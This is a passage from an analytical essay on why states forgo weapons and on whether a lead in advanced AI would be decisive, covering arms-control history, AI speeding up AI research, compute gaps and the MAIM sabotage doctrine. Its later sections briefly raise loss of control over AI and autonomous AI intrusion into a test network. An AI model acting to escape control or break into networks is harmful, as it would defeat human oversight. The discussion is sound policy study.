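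The estimate is a good argument that the committee's advice was safe. But York made it knowing when the Soviet tests had taken place, which Truman could not have known in 1950. A Soviet lead of five years was then as easy to imagine as one of five months. Had the two sides taken Fermi and Rabi's pledge, they could also have argued endlessly over whether the bomb the Soviets tested in August 1953 broke it.

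### Small chances of a large gain

A weapon that will probably fail can still be worth pursuing if success would matter enough. In the model from the first section, suppose that research costs 3 and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon. If only one state has the weapon, it is worth 40 to that state, and the rival loses 50. A state that does the research alone can expect to gain 0.1 × 40 − 3 = 1, while its rival can expect to lose 0.1 × 50 = 5. If both do the research, each loses 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though both governments think the weapon will probably never work.

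With these numbers, each state would abstain regardless of its rival only if the chance of success were below 6 per cent. Oppenheimer's committee could not argue that the chance was so low, because it had itself put it above one half. It had to persuade Truman that the loss from a Soviet monopoly would be small, which depended on how Soviet leaders would behave with a weapon that nobody had yet built.

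Lee DuBridge signed the majority opinion in 1949 and made a similar argument against biological weapons twenty years later, as Nixon's science adviser. He won the second time, when officials could draw on 25 years of research on biological weapons and had nuclear weapons to use instead. The hydrogen bomb, by contrast, was a far more powerful version of the weapon the United States already relied on most.

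The ABM Treaty showed that large possible gains do not always rule out agreement, but under that treaty each side could count on years of warning. Governments had no such warning in 1946 and 1949. Uranium plants were hard to find without inspectors, and the first clear sign of a hydrogen bomb would have been a successful test. MIRVs were similarly hard to limit because satellites could be used to count missiles but not the warheads inside them.

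A country that is ahead has the most reason not to develop a new weapon. The introduction to *Aerial Bombardment*, by an American naval captain, describes how Britain hired the inventor Robert Fulton in 1804 to develop submarine warfare. Earl St Vincent, a British admiral, called the prime minister a fool for encouraging a kind of war that "they who commanded the seas did not want". After the victory at Trafalgar in 1805 left Britain with no serious rival at sea, the government stopped paying Fulton. Other countries eventually built submarines anyway, and in the First World War German submarines nearly ended Britain's command of the sea.

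## What changes leaders' minds about a weapon

Governments came to believe that a weapon offered no unilateral advantage on very different kinds of evidence, and their rivals often disagreed.

| Case | Ground of the belief | Evidence behind it | Did both sides hold it? | Did officials fear cheating? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Little use to a country with nuclear weapons | 25 years of research and a review of military value | No. The Soviet Union expanded its programme | Yes, but American officials thought it gave them no reason to build | In the United States, since 1969 |
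| Nationwide missile defence | The rival would cancel the gain | Estimates of costs and deaths, and weaknesses of the radars | Unclear. American officials disagreed, and Soviet motives are uncertain | Yes, so the treaty had detailed rules on radars and tests | In American policy, from the late 1960s to 2025, except under Reagan |
| Bases in Antarctica | Little use, but high denial value | Distance, cost and intelligence on Soviet activity | Probably | Yes, but inspection was easy | Since the late 1950s |
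| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Missiles did the job better | Orbits and the performance of missiles | Largely, though the Soviet Union kept a close substitute | Little | Since the 1960s, but in doubt from 2024 |
| Bombs dropped from balloons | Useless at the time | Failed attempts with balloons | Mostly | Little, since the ban covered only use in war | From 1899 to about 1907 |
| The hydrogen bomb | Atomic bombs were enough | The size of targets and of the existing stock | No. Even in Washington only some advisers held it | Yes, though some thought they could detect tests from a distance | It lost the argument within three months |

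Both sides probably agreed about Antarctica and bombs in orbit, where much of the evidence came from distances and orbits, which are the same for everyone. American officials judged biological weapons against the other weapons the United States had. That comparison could not persuade a government with different enemies or higher hopes for the science. With missile defence, nuclear explosions can blind any country's radar, but rivals differ in whether they can afford to respond.

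None of these beliefs rested mainly on harm to the builder, though Nixon's warning about global epidemics comes close.

### Tests and trials

Technical results did a lot to discredit missile defence, but rarely on their own. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) quotes Jerome Wiesner, who directed the staff of a 1957 government study of nuclear defence and later became President Kennedy's science adviser. The study convinced him that "it was not really feasible to protect the American people" in a nuclear war. But he also assumed that the Soviet Union would try to match whatever the United States did, which no engineering test could show.

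Biological weapons fit this explanation worst, because the United States gave them up after its field trials had succeeded. A trial can show that a weapon works without showing that a government needs it. But technical success can weaken the case for restraint, as it did in 1951, when scientists found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb.

### Experts who carry an argument abroad

Adler credits the ABM Treaty to an "epistemic community", a network of experts with recognised authority in a field and shared ideas about causes and policy. In this account, American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control, their government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. Evangelista studies the Soviet side in *Unarmed Forces*, using Russian archives and interviews, and concludes that international networks of scientists and activists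 were at times crucial because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

The best-known network was the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both blocs. To influence the treaty through this network, American scientists had to persuade Soviet colleagues, who then had to persuade their leaders. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, finds strong evidence only that the Americans persuaded their Soviet colleagues. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who knew him credited the change to informal meetings in between. In 1967 a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a conference, and political leaders learned of the dispute. But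 there is hardly any record of scientists appealing to those leaders directly.

*Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, in Physics Today, describes a letter in which Soviet scientists credited American physicists with helping to convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and would drive an arms race. They sent the letter after Reagan had announced his own missile defence programme, when they wanted to know where American scientists now stood, so they had some reason to be generous with credit.

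Soviet leaders may have concluded that their own system would not work. Rani thinks this about as likely as the view that the scientists' argument was crucial. Adler lists other Soviet reasons, including the American lead in technology, the arrival of MIRVs and the wish to make equality with the United States official. Kosygin's remarks in London in February 1967 show that he already knew the argument against missile defence but rejected its conclusion.

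Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, goes further and denies that Moscow ever accepted the American logic. He notes that the Soviet Union greatly increased its warheads after 1972, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because that year's interim agreement did not limit warheads and the United States was adding them too.

This explanation also fits biological weapons worst. Soviet scientists used foreign discoveries in genetics to argue for a larger weapons programme, so ideas from abroad can make a weapon look more useful as easily as less useful. Rani also chose to study Pugwash because it was a likely success, so the study is better evidence of what such meetings can achieve at best than of what they usually achieve.

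### A weapon that already does the job

The best single explanation for why leaders decide they can do without a weapon is that another weapon already keeps their country secure. In the Cold War, that other weapon was nearly always nuclear. American officials could give up biological retaliation because they had nuclear retaliation. Missiles in silos and submarines made bombs in orbit and on the seabed redundant. Governments could leave their cities undefended against missiles because they could threaten the attacker's cities in return.

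This explains why restraint was easier for the superpowers than it would have been for a country without nuclear weapons. Several of the Cold War's successful bans depended partly on governments keeping their most destructive weapon. When governments discussed giving up the atomic bomb in 1946, they had no comparable weapon to fall back on.

A substitute reduces the need for a weapon, but officials may still worry about what happens if only the rival has it. Chemical weapons are the weakest example of a substitute changing leaders' minds, since both superpowers kept large stocks of them despite having nuclear weapons.

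### Cost and the armed services

Weak military support helped to end the American biological programme, while the Joint Chiefs fought harder for chemical weapons. Sean Watts, whose work CNAS reviews, finds that weapons tend to be hard to regulate once armed forces have built them into their operations.

Missile defence is the clearest exception, because the Joint Chiefs wanted it. The Soviet biological programme had weak military support, but the promise of genetic engineering saved it. That case is a warning that a good new argument and a powerful patron can be enough to preserve an unpopular programme.

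### Public revulsion

CNAS suggests that governments weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness". The ban on blinding lasers fits this well, since armies gave up lasers that blind permanently but kept ones that dazzle temporarily, which do much the same job with less suffering. The results are not always logical. Police forces use expanding bullets that many states have agreed not to use in war, and governments may use riot gas on their own citizens but not on enemy soldiers.

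When a state gives up a weapon, fear of retaliation can look like moral revulsion. Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with it. It is hard to tell how much of the decision came from shame and how much from concern for German prisoners.

Nuclear weapons are the weakest example of revulsion changing leaders' minds. CNAS points out that they cause more suffering than chemical weapons and do lasting damage to the environment, but are so effective that the governments that have them won't give them up. In 1949 Fermi and Rabi called the hydrogen bomb evil, and Truman approved it anyway. The debate was largely secret, so the public had no chance to object before he did. Revulsion seems to matter most when the military case for a weapon is already weak, as it was for biological weapons.

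### Is arms control possible only where it is unnecessary?

In *House of Cards* (1992), Colin Gray argued that arms control has never worked and never can. His "Arms Control Paradox" is that the more reason states have to fight, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. Bauer's *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms* summarizes this as arms control being "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". On this view, states agree to treaties after their political relations improve.

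One reply is that rivals have reached agreements in bad times. *When the World's at Stake*, in War on the Rocks, finds that arms control has been possible both in tense periods and in better ones. Nixon, for example, signed the ABM Treaty less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbours. But Gray could answer that the treaty was unimportant. Even Rani, who admires it, concedes that neither side had plans for a full national defence in 1972, and doubts that the treaty did much to slow the growth in warheads.

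The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles removed weapons that both sides had deployed. That September, Reagan's senior advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Vaynman thinks this uncertainty probably helped make the treaty possible. A government that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to negotiate. If political change makes it less sure, the possible gains may justify the risk, provided the inspections are strict. Gray's defenders can say that Gorbachev had already made the Soviet Union less hostile, but the two governments were still far from friendly and insisted on some of the most intrusive inspections of the Cold War.

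Gray is right that an agreement rarely restrains a government determined to fight. But he is wrong to divide states into those determined to fight and those with nothing to fear from each other. Many rivals are unsure which kind they face, and may arm out of fear when both would prefer not to. His claim is also hard to test, because its supporters can dismiss any successful treaty as unnecessary.

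### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman explain why arms control is rare without assuming that states want weapons for their own sake. In their model, one state can arm in secret and a rival can try to detect it. Being stronger would let the first state demand more, so without an agreement it arms, and the rival may respond by arming itself or going to war. Both would be better off avoiding this outcome, so the rival can offer concessions in return for restraint and withdraw them if it catches the first state cheating.

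A simplified example shows how much detection an agreement needs. The numbers are illustrative, and future payoffs count as much as present ones. Suppose a year of secret work costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of producing a weapon. If being caught is worth 0, having the weapon is worth 30 and keeping the agreement is worth 10. Cheating then has an expected gain of 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5.

The cheating state loses the 10 if the weapon works, because its rival then sees the weapon, or if the attempt fails and inspectors catch it. If inspectors catch a failed attempt with probability *q*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*q*). Cheating stops being worthwhile once *q* reaches 0.375.

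| Chance that a year's work succeeds | Value of having the weapon | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 30 | 37.5 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 30 | 71 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 10 | None |

Inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. Suppose that if inspections caught more than half of failed attempts, the rival would learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement. Any detection rate between 37.5 and 50 per cent would then satisfy both sides in the first row, but no rate would in the second, so the states arm even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however tempting the weapon.

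The last row shows how a belief that a weapon is of little use can replace inspections. But this depends on how useful the weapon is to the state that might cheat. American officials had good reason to think biological weapons were of little use to their own country, but they could not infer from this how closely they needed to watch the Soviet Union.

The years between the world wars fit the model well. The great powers limited battleships in 1922 and 1930 without inspectors, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of such large ships. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would reveal how little it had in its stores, what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

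Better inspection methods can reveal fewer military secrets. For the 1987 missile treaty, the Americans devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust the inspector to keep everything else secret.

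The trade-off cannot explain every failure. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before its enforcement matters. For example, Truman did not propose a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, even though it might have needed few inspectors. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through an agreement. This seems too optimistic, because the rival would have to sign an agreement that made it inferior.

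### When civilian and military uses look alike

To find which technologies make this trade-off worst, Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 of them by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Technologies with both problems fall into Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone".

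| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology |

Nuclear power shows why the second quality matters. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors need close access. But a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and many governments have accepted inspections. The BWC is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe find in the dead zone, and they consider it badly flawed because nobody could verify compliance. They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too.

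Space technology moved into the dead zone as it developed. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. The Soviet Union wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. American officials feared that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

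Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in 1972 but not in 1964 because satellite cameras had improved. In a later paper, Vaynman and Volpe argue instead that the rockets themselves had changed. Military missiles had moved into silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads, so American analysts could now tell them apart. Both changes probably helped, but there is little evidence to separate their effects, since only two of the technologies, long-range rockets and early satellites, were ever in the easiest category.

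### Worthless, or only abandoned?

Most successful bans cover weapons of limited effectiveness, as CNAS concludes, but a judgment of effectiveness made after a ban may just repeat the official reasons for it. Explaining a ban by the weapon's ineffectiveness is circular if the weapon was judged ineffective because governments gave it up.

The best protection is to use only what officials thought before they decided. On that evidence, usefulness and restraint do not always go together.

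| | Governments gave it up or limited it | Governments kept it |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials saw little use for it** | American biological weapons, bombs in orbit | Chemical weapons during the Cold War |
| **Officials valued it** | Battleships in 1922, intermediate-range missiles in 1987 | The hydrogen bomb, MIRVs |

Chemical weapons and battleships are the most informative cases here because officials' opinions of the weapons alone don't explain what governments did. Governments kept gas despite officials' low opinion of it because they feared being without it. They were able to limit battleships, which they valued highly, because the ships were easy to monitor.

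Officials often write down their doubts about a weapon when somebody proposes a ban, but they may leave no record of one that engineers quietly dropped. Famous treaties also attract historians. Vaynman and Volpe reduce the resulting bias by including failed negotiations, but their list covers only technologies that states used to arm themselves. Nobody knows how many possible weapons rivals left undeveloped without discussing them.

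### How the beliefs broke

New techniques ended some beliefs that a weapon offered no advantage. Powered aircraft undermined the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, and the promise of genetic engineering revived Soviet interest in biological weapons. But the United States did not rebuild its biological arsenal, even though scientists could foresee, within a decade of the Biological Weapons Convention, that such weapons could become more effective. It could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, so better biological weapons did not meet any new need.

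A new adversary can give leaders a reason to build a weapon even if they still believe it wouldn't work against their old rival. President George W. Bush could leave the ABM Treaty to defend against missiles from much poorer countries without believing that a shield would work against Russia. Dodge notes that the United States and Russia signed another treaty reducing their offensive forces soon after he announced the withdrawal. This counts against predictions of an immediate arms race, though Russia later unveiled weapons designed to avoid American interceptors.

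Beliefs about a weapon can change fastest under a new government. Reagan rejected the case against missile defence in a single speech, years before the new technology was ready. Agreements can also fail while the weapons and opinions of them stay the same. Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty's transparency arrangements a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* recounts.

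The ABM Treaty still restrained Reagan, but when Trump ordered a national shield in 2025, there was no treaty left to slow him down.

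## Whether a lead in advanced AI would last or decide anything

Some writers expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 description of this advantage as enough "to achieve complete world domination". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as able as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) Two governments that expected such an advantage could not also believe that the technology offers no unilateral advantage. In the model from the first section, *b* and *d* would both be enormous, since a state could dominate the world if it alone built the technology and lose its independence if only its rival did.

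Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that it was plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) breaks this kind of argument into steps. First, AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so progress speeds up. A small lead then becomes a large gap, because better AI produces still better AI. Finally, the leader uses its AI to invent weapons, run factories and break into enemy computers, until it can disarm even a nuclear power. The argument also assumes that the leader can control the AI it has built.

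A government does not need to find all this likely. If a sceptic gives each of the three steps an even chance, assuming the steps before it hold, the conclusion still has a one-in-eight chance of being true. In the earlier hydrogen bomb example, each state would abstain whatever its rival did only if the chance of success was below 6 per cent. Critics therefore have to show that at least one step is very unlikely, or that a rival could cancel the gain.

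### AI that speeds up AI research

The first step has the most evidence. Between August and October 2026, researchers from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

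The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check the finding about bottlenecks, which matters most for whether the acceleration will continue.

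A single doubling is also much less than Aschenbrenner's argument needs. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that speeding up coding has limited benefit because of the other parts of research, though some colleagues disagree. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that part eight times faster. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. For a larger speedup, AI would also have to choose the experiments, run them and interpret the results. Mowshowitz thinks this could happen soon, and that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

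Google DeepMind has made conflicting statements about its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

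Both statements could be true. Research often gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so a lab may need more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster over a year. The October report drew on an internal capabilities index that had risen steadily, which is better evidence about the pace than a remark in an interview. But DeepMind and Anthropic may be at different stages.

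### What a lead of a few months is worth

Faster research helps the follower too, once it has similar AI. If the follower reaches every level of capability four months after the leader, the gap in time stays constant, but the gap in capability depends on how fast the leader is progressing.

| Leader's pace over the last four months | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 |
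| Twice the old pace | 8 |
| Five times | 20 |
| Twelve times | 48 |

If progress speeds up to twice its old pace and no further, the gap grows to eight months of progress at the old pace and stays there. The gap keeps growing only while the pace keeps rising, so the second step of the argument depends on continued acceleration.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI improving through numbered levels, and doubt that level 30 AI would let its owner dominate a rival at level 29. Dominance might require the rival to still be at level 15. If each level represents three months of progress at the old pace, that gap equals 45 months of progress. A leader four months ahead would need to advance more than 11 times as fast as before to open it. At twice the old pace, the leader would be fewer than three levels ahead.

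Four months is close to the lag that analysts measure between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. Several earlier open-weight models were about two to six months behind when released. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

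The lag depends on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cyber capability than in general capability. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

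These figures are also only a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China. Some open-weight models are American, including one from Amazon that was 177 days behind in December, and Chinese companies do not publish all their models. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, and Raschka notes that private models may have reached the same scores earlier, which would make the true lag longer. Even so, a Chinese company had come within about three months of the best public American model with much less computing power.

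### Chips, ideas and theft

To measure China's shortage of computing power, Epoch AI researchers Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the country's largest AI data centres in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted its cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power its computers could draw, then combined this with sales figures for Huawei's chips. They estimated that the site had computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

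Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think American export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030. China has plenty of electricity, though this is of limited use without chips. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* that the many power plants China is building could help narrow the gap.

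A shortage of chips matters less if progress comes mainly from better methods. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that improved algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Unlike chips, ideas can spread when researchers change jobs or publish, which helps to explain how the follower stays so close. But Kaplan thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

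Chips could become even more important if AI does the research. A country with many human scientists can partly make up for having fewer chips. Once the scientists are programs, their number depends on how many copies the country can run, so a country with a tenth of its rival's chips would have a tenth as many researchers. This is probably the best reason to think a lead measured in months today could grow into a lasting one. It holds only if AI can replace human researchers, and the METR study found AI helping them rather than replacing them.

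A follower can also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the highest level would stop a determined state from doing this. Analysts generally put AI companies at level two or three. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers the leader's model gives, a technique called distillation that doesn't require a break-in. Theft would limit how far ahead a leader could get. But a stolen model is much less useful to a state that lacks the chips to run many copies of it, and better AI might help companies keep thieves out.

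### From better models to military power

Even a large lead in AI is worth little in a war until a state has turned it into weapons and trained people to use them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new technologies are generally adopted slowly. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow process of changing how organisations work. Factory owners took decades to benefit from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Where mistakes can kill people, users have good reason to be slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to change the economy over decades.

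Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 study in which Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe concluded from the history of technologies such as electricity that states are unlikely to turn AI progress quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and AI cannot build them quickly while robots remain limited.

The usual reply is that AI research happens inside a few companies, so it can speed up without the rest of society adopting anything. A superintelligence might then do the engineering needed to redesign factories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming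 people at most tasks. But few AI researchers have run a factory or bought weapons for an army, so their opinions about manufacturing and military procurement deserve less weight.

Frightened governments can also move quickly. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb less than three years after Truman approved the programme. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay does not settle how fast an army would adopt it.

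Slow adoption weakens Aschenbrenner's argument more than it seems to, because the delay affects both sides. Suppose each state needs three years to turn a breakthrough into working weapons, and the follower makes the breakthrough four months after the leader. The leader's weapons arrive four months before the follower's. The leader could win with that head start only if it used the weapons almost immediately.

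Computer attacks are the main exception, since a state can use a new program the day it finishes writing it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, working without human help, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody was actively defending that network, and the systems that control nuclear forces are presumably harder to reach. Still, the result makes computer attacks the most likely way for a short lead in AI to have large military effects.

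### Finding submarines and missile launchers

A state leading in AI could dominate a nuclear rival only if it could stop that rival from retaliating. Nuclear states protect their weapons mainly by hiding them, in submarines at sea and on launchers that move by road. Some analysts worry that AI could find these weapons by combing through data from many sensors. Others worry about a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon argues, in an essay that Rendall and colleagues cite, that states could thwart such efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. AI might also help the defender hide its forces.

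An attack of this kind has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has six submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 106, or about 34 per cent. At 99.9 per cent for each, it rises to about 90 per cent. In practice the results would be correlated, because one new sensor might expose every submarine and one good decoy might save most of the launchers.

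Some American officials considering anti-ballistic missiles in 1969 saw that a modest missile defence could stop the few weapons that survived a first strike. Aschenbrenner expects a much larger defence. Amadori and colleagues quote his prediction that robot factories could produce "thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile".

In the earlier calculation for Golden Dome, an orbital defence needed 1,600 interceptors to stop one additional $100 million missile, so the defender would spend less than the attacker only if each interceptor cost less than $62,500. Robot factories might make interceptors that cheaply, but a rival a few months behind could use its own factories to make cheaper missiles and decoys. A shield against a major nuclear power therefore still requires a large lead in AI over that power.

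There is little public evidence on whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, since navies keep their methods of finding submarines secret. Two scholars whom Rendall and colleagues quote, Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, think a superintelligence would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods. On this view, people guessing what it could do to a deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but the same argument could support almost any prediction, and a superintelligence would still be bound by the physics of how sound travels through seawater.

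Fear of an attack meant to destroy a state's weapons could be dangerous in a crisis even if the attack would fail. Without a war, that fear may still lead a government to spend heavily on new weapons, which is roughly how Brendan Green thinks the accuracy of American missiles put pressure on the Soviet Union in the 1970s. AI could therefore bring a military advantage without being decisive.

### Sabotage as an answer to a lead

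In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that superintelligence might let one state dominate the rest, but they think its rivals would stop it first. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate could secretly damage the rival's AI project, openly attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the underlying claim as being that sabotage is cheaper and more likely to work than trying to win the race. If every leading state knows this, none gains by trying to dominate.

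The reasoning resembles McNamara's argument against missile defence, in which the rival also cancels the gain. The rival does not need a high chance of success to do this. In the hydrogen bomb example, research cost 3 and had a 10 per cent chance of producing something worth 40, for an expected gain of 1. If the rival has a one-in-four chance of wrecking a project that would otherwise succeed, the expected return falls from 4 to 0.1 × 0.75 × 40 = 3, which only covers the cost.

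Soviet leaders could answer an American missile defence by building missiles at home, whereas a government that sabotaged a rival's AI project would have to attack another country in peacetime. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless. Many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to take such a risk. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

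It is hard to say whether a rival state could see a lead in advanced AI developing. McNamara's argument worked partly because a rival could count radars and launchers in satellite images years before a defence was ready. The Huawei study shows that satellite images can also reveal large data centres, and that the cooling equipment indicates which buildings probably hold AI chips, but the images cannot show what the chips are doing. Estimates of capacity are also imprecise, with a 90 per cent range for the Huawei site of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. A spy inside the company could learn more, but deterrence would then depend on having a spy there.

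Each side would also need to know which acts would provoke an attack. It is hard to tell when ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance, especially if AI is already helping with most of it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the plan needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, is more pessimistic.

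Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage deserves further study but could only delay progress. Bombing a data centre does not destroy the methods researchers have discovered, and better methods need fewer chips. Suppose the number of chips needed to train a particular model falls by two thirds every year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Saboteurs would have to find smaller and smaller sites, which might eventually be hidden in ordinary office buildings.

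### Racing when the prize is uncertain

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a government should not race even if it cares only about its own country. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then change them in two steps. The table shows one state's payoffs.

| | Races alone | Neither races | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters see it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
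| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that a lead would be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are a prisoner's dilemma. The dangers, including war and loss of control, make a race worse for both sides but leave each with the same reason to enter it. Only the last change alters that incentive. A state that expects its rival to hold back then has nothing to gain by racing, although it would still do better by racing if its rival did.

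The result depends on an exact tie. If racing alone is worth 3.1 instead of 3, the prisoner's dilemma returns, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not establish that the value falls all the way to 3. They ask readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, but that order is in doubt. Their doubts about a decisive lead show that supporters of racing have exaggerated the advantage it would bring, but not that the advantage has disappeared.

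Their better argument is that each state's choice affects the other's. No state is certain to race, but one that starts may persuade its rival that restraint is hopeless. The fear that restraint is hopeless also drove the spiral in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

### The civilian value of AI

States would want advanced AI even if it had no military use, because it could speed up economic growth, help cure diseases and take over work that people now do. Amadori and colleagues describe a group of experts who expect AI to replace much human labour without overturning the balance of power. A government that agreed with them would still want the technology, but would have no reason to fear being conquered by the first country to build AGI.

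In the model, these benefits are part of *v*, and once *v* exceeds the cost of building, the states are in deadlock. Banning biological weapons, orbital bombs and military bases in Antarctica meant giving up almost no civilian value. Civilian value also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. If the research in the sabotage example brought civilian benefits worth 3 that the saboteur could not destroy, those benefits would cover the research's whole cost, and any remaining chance of dominance would be an additional gain.

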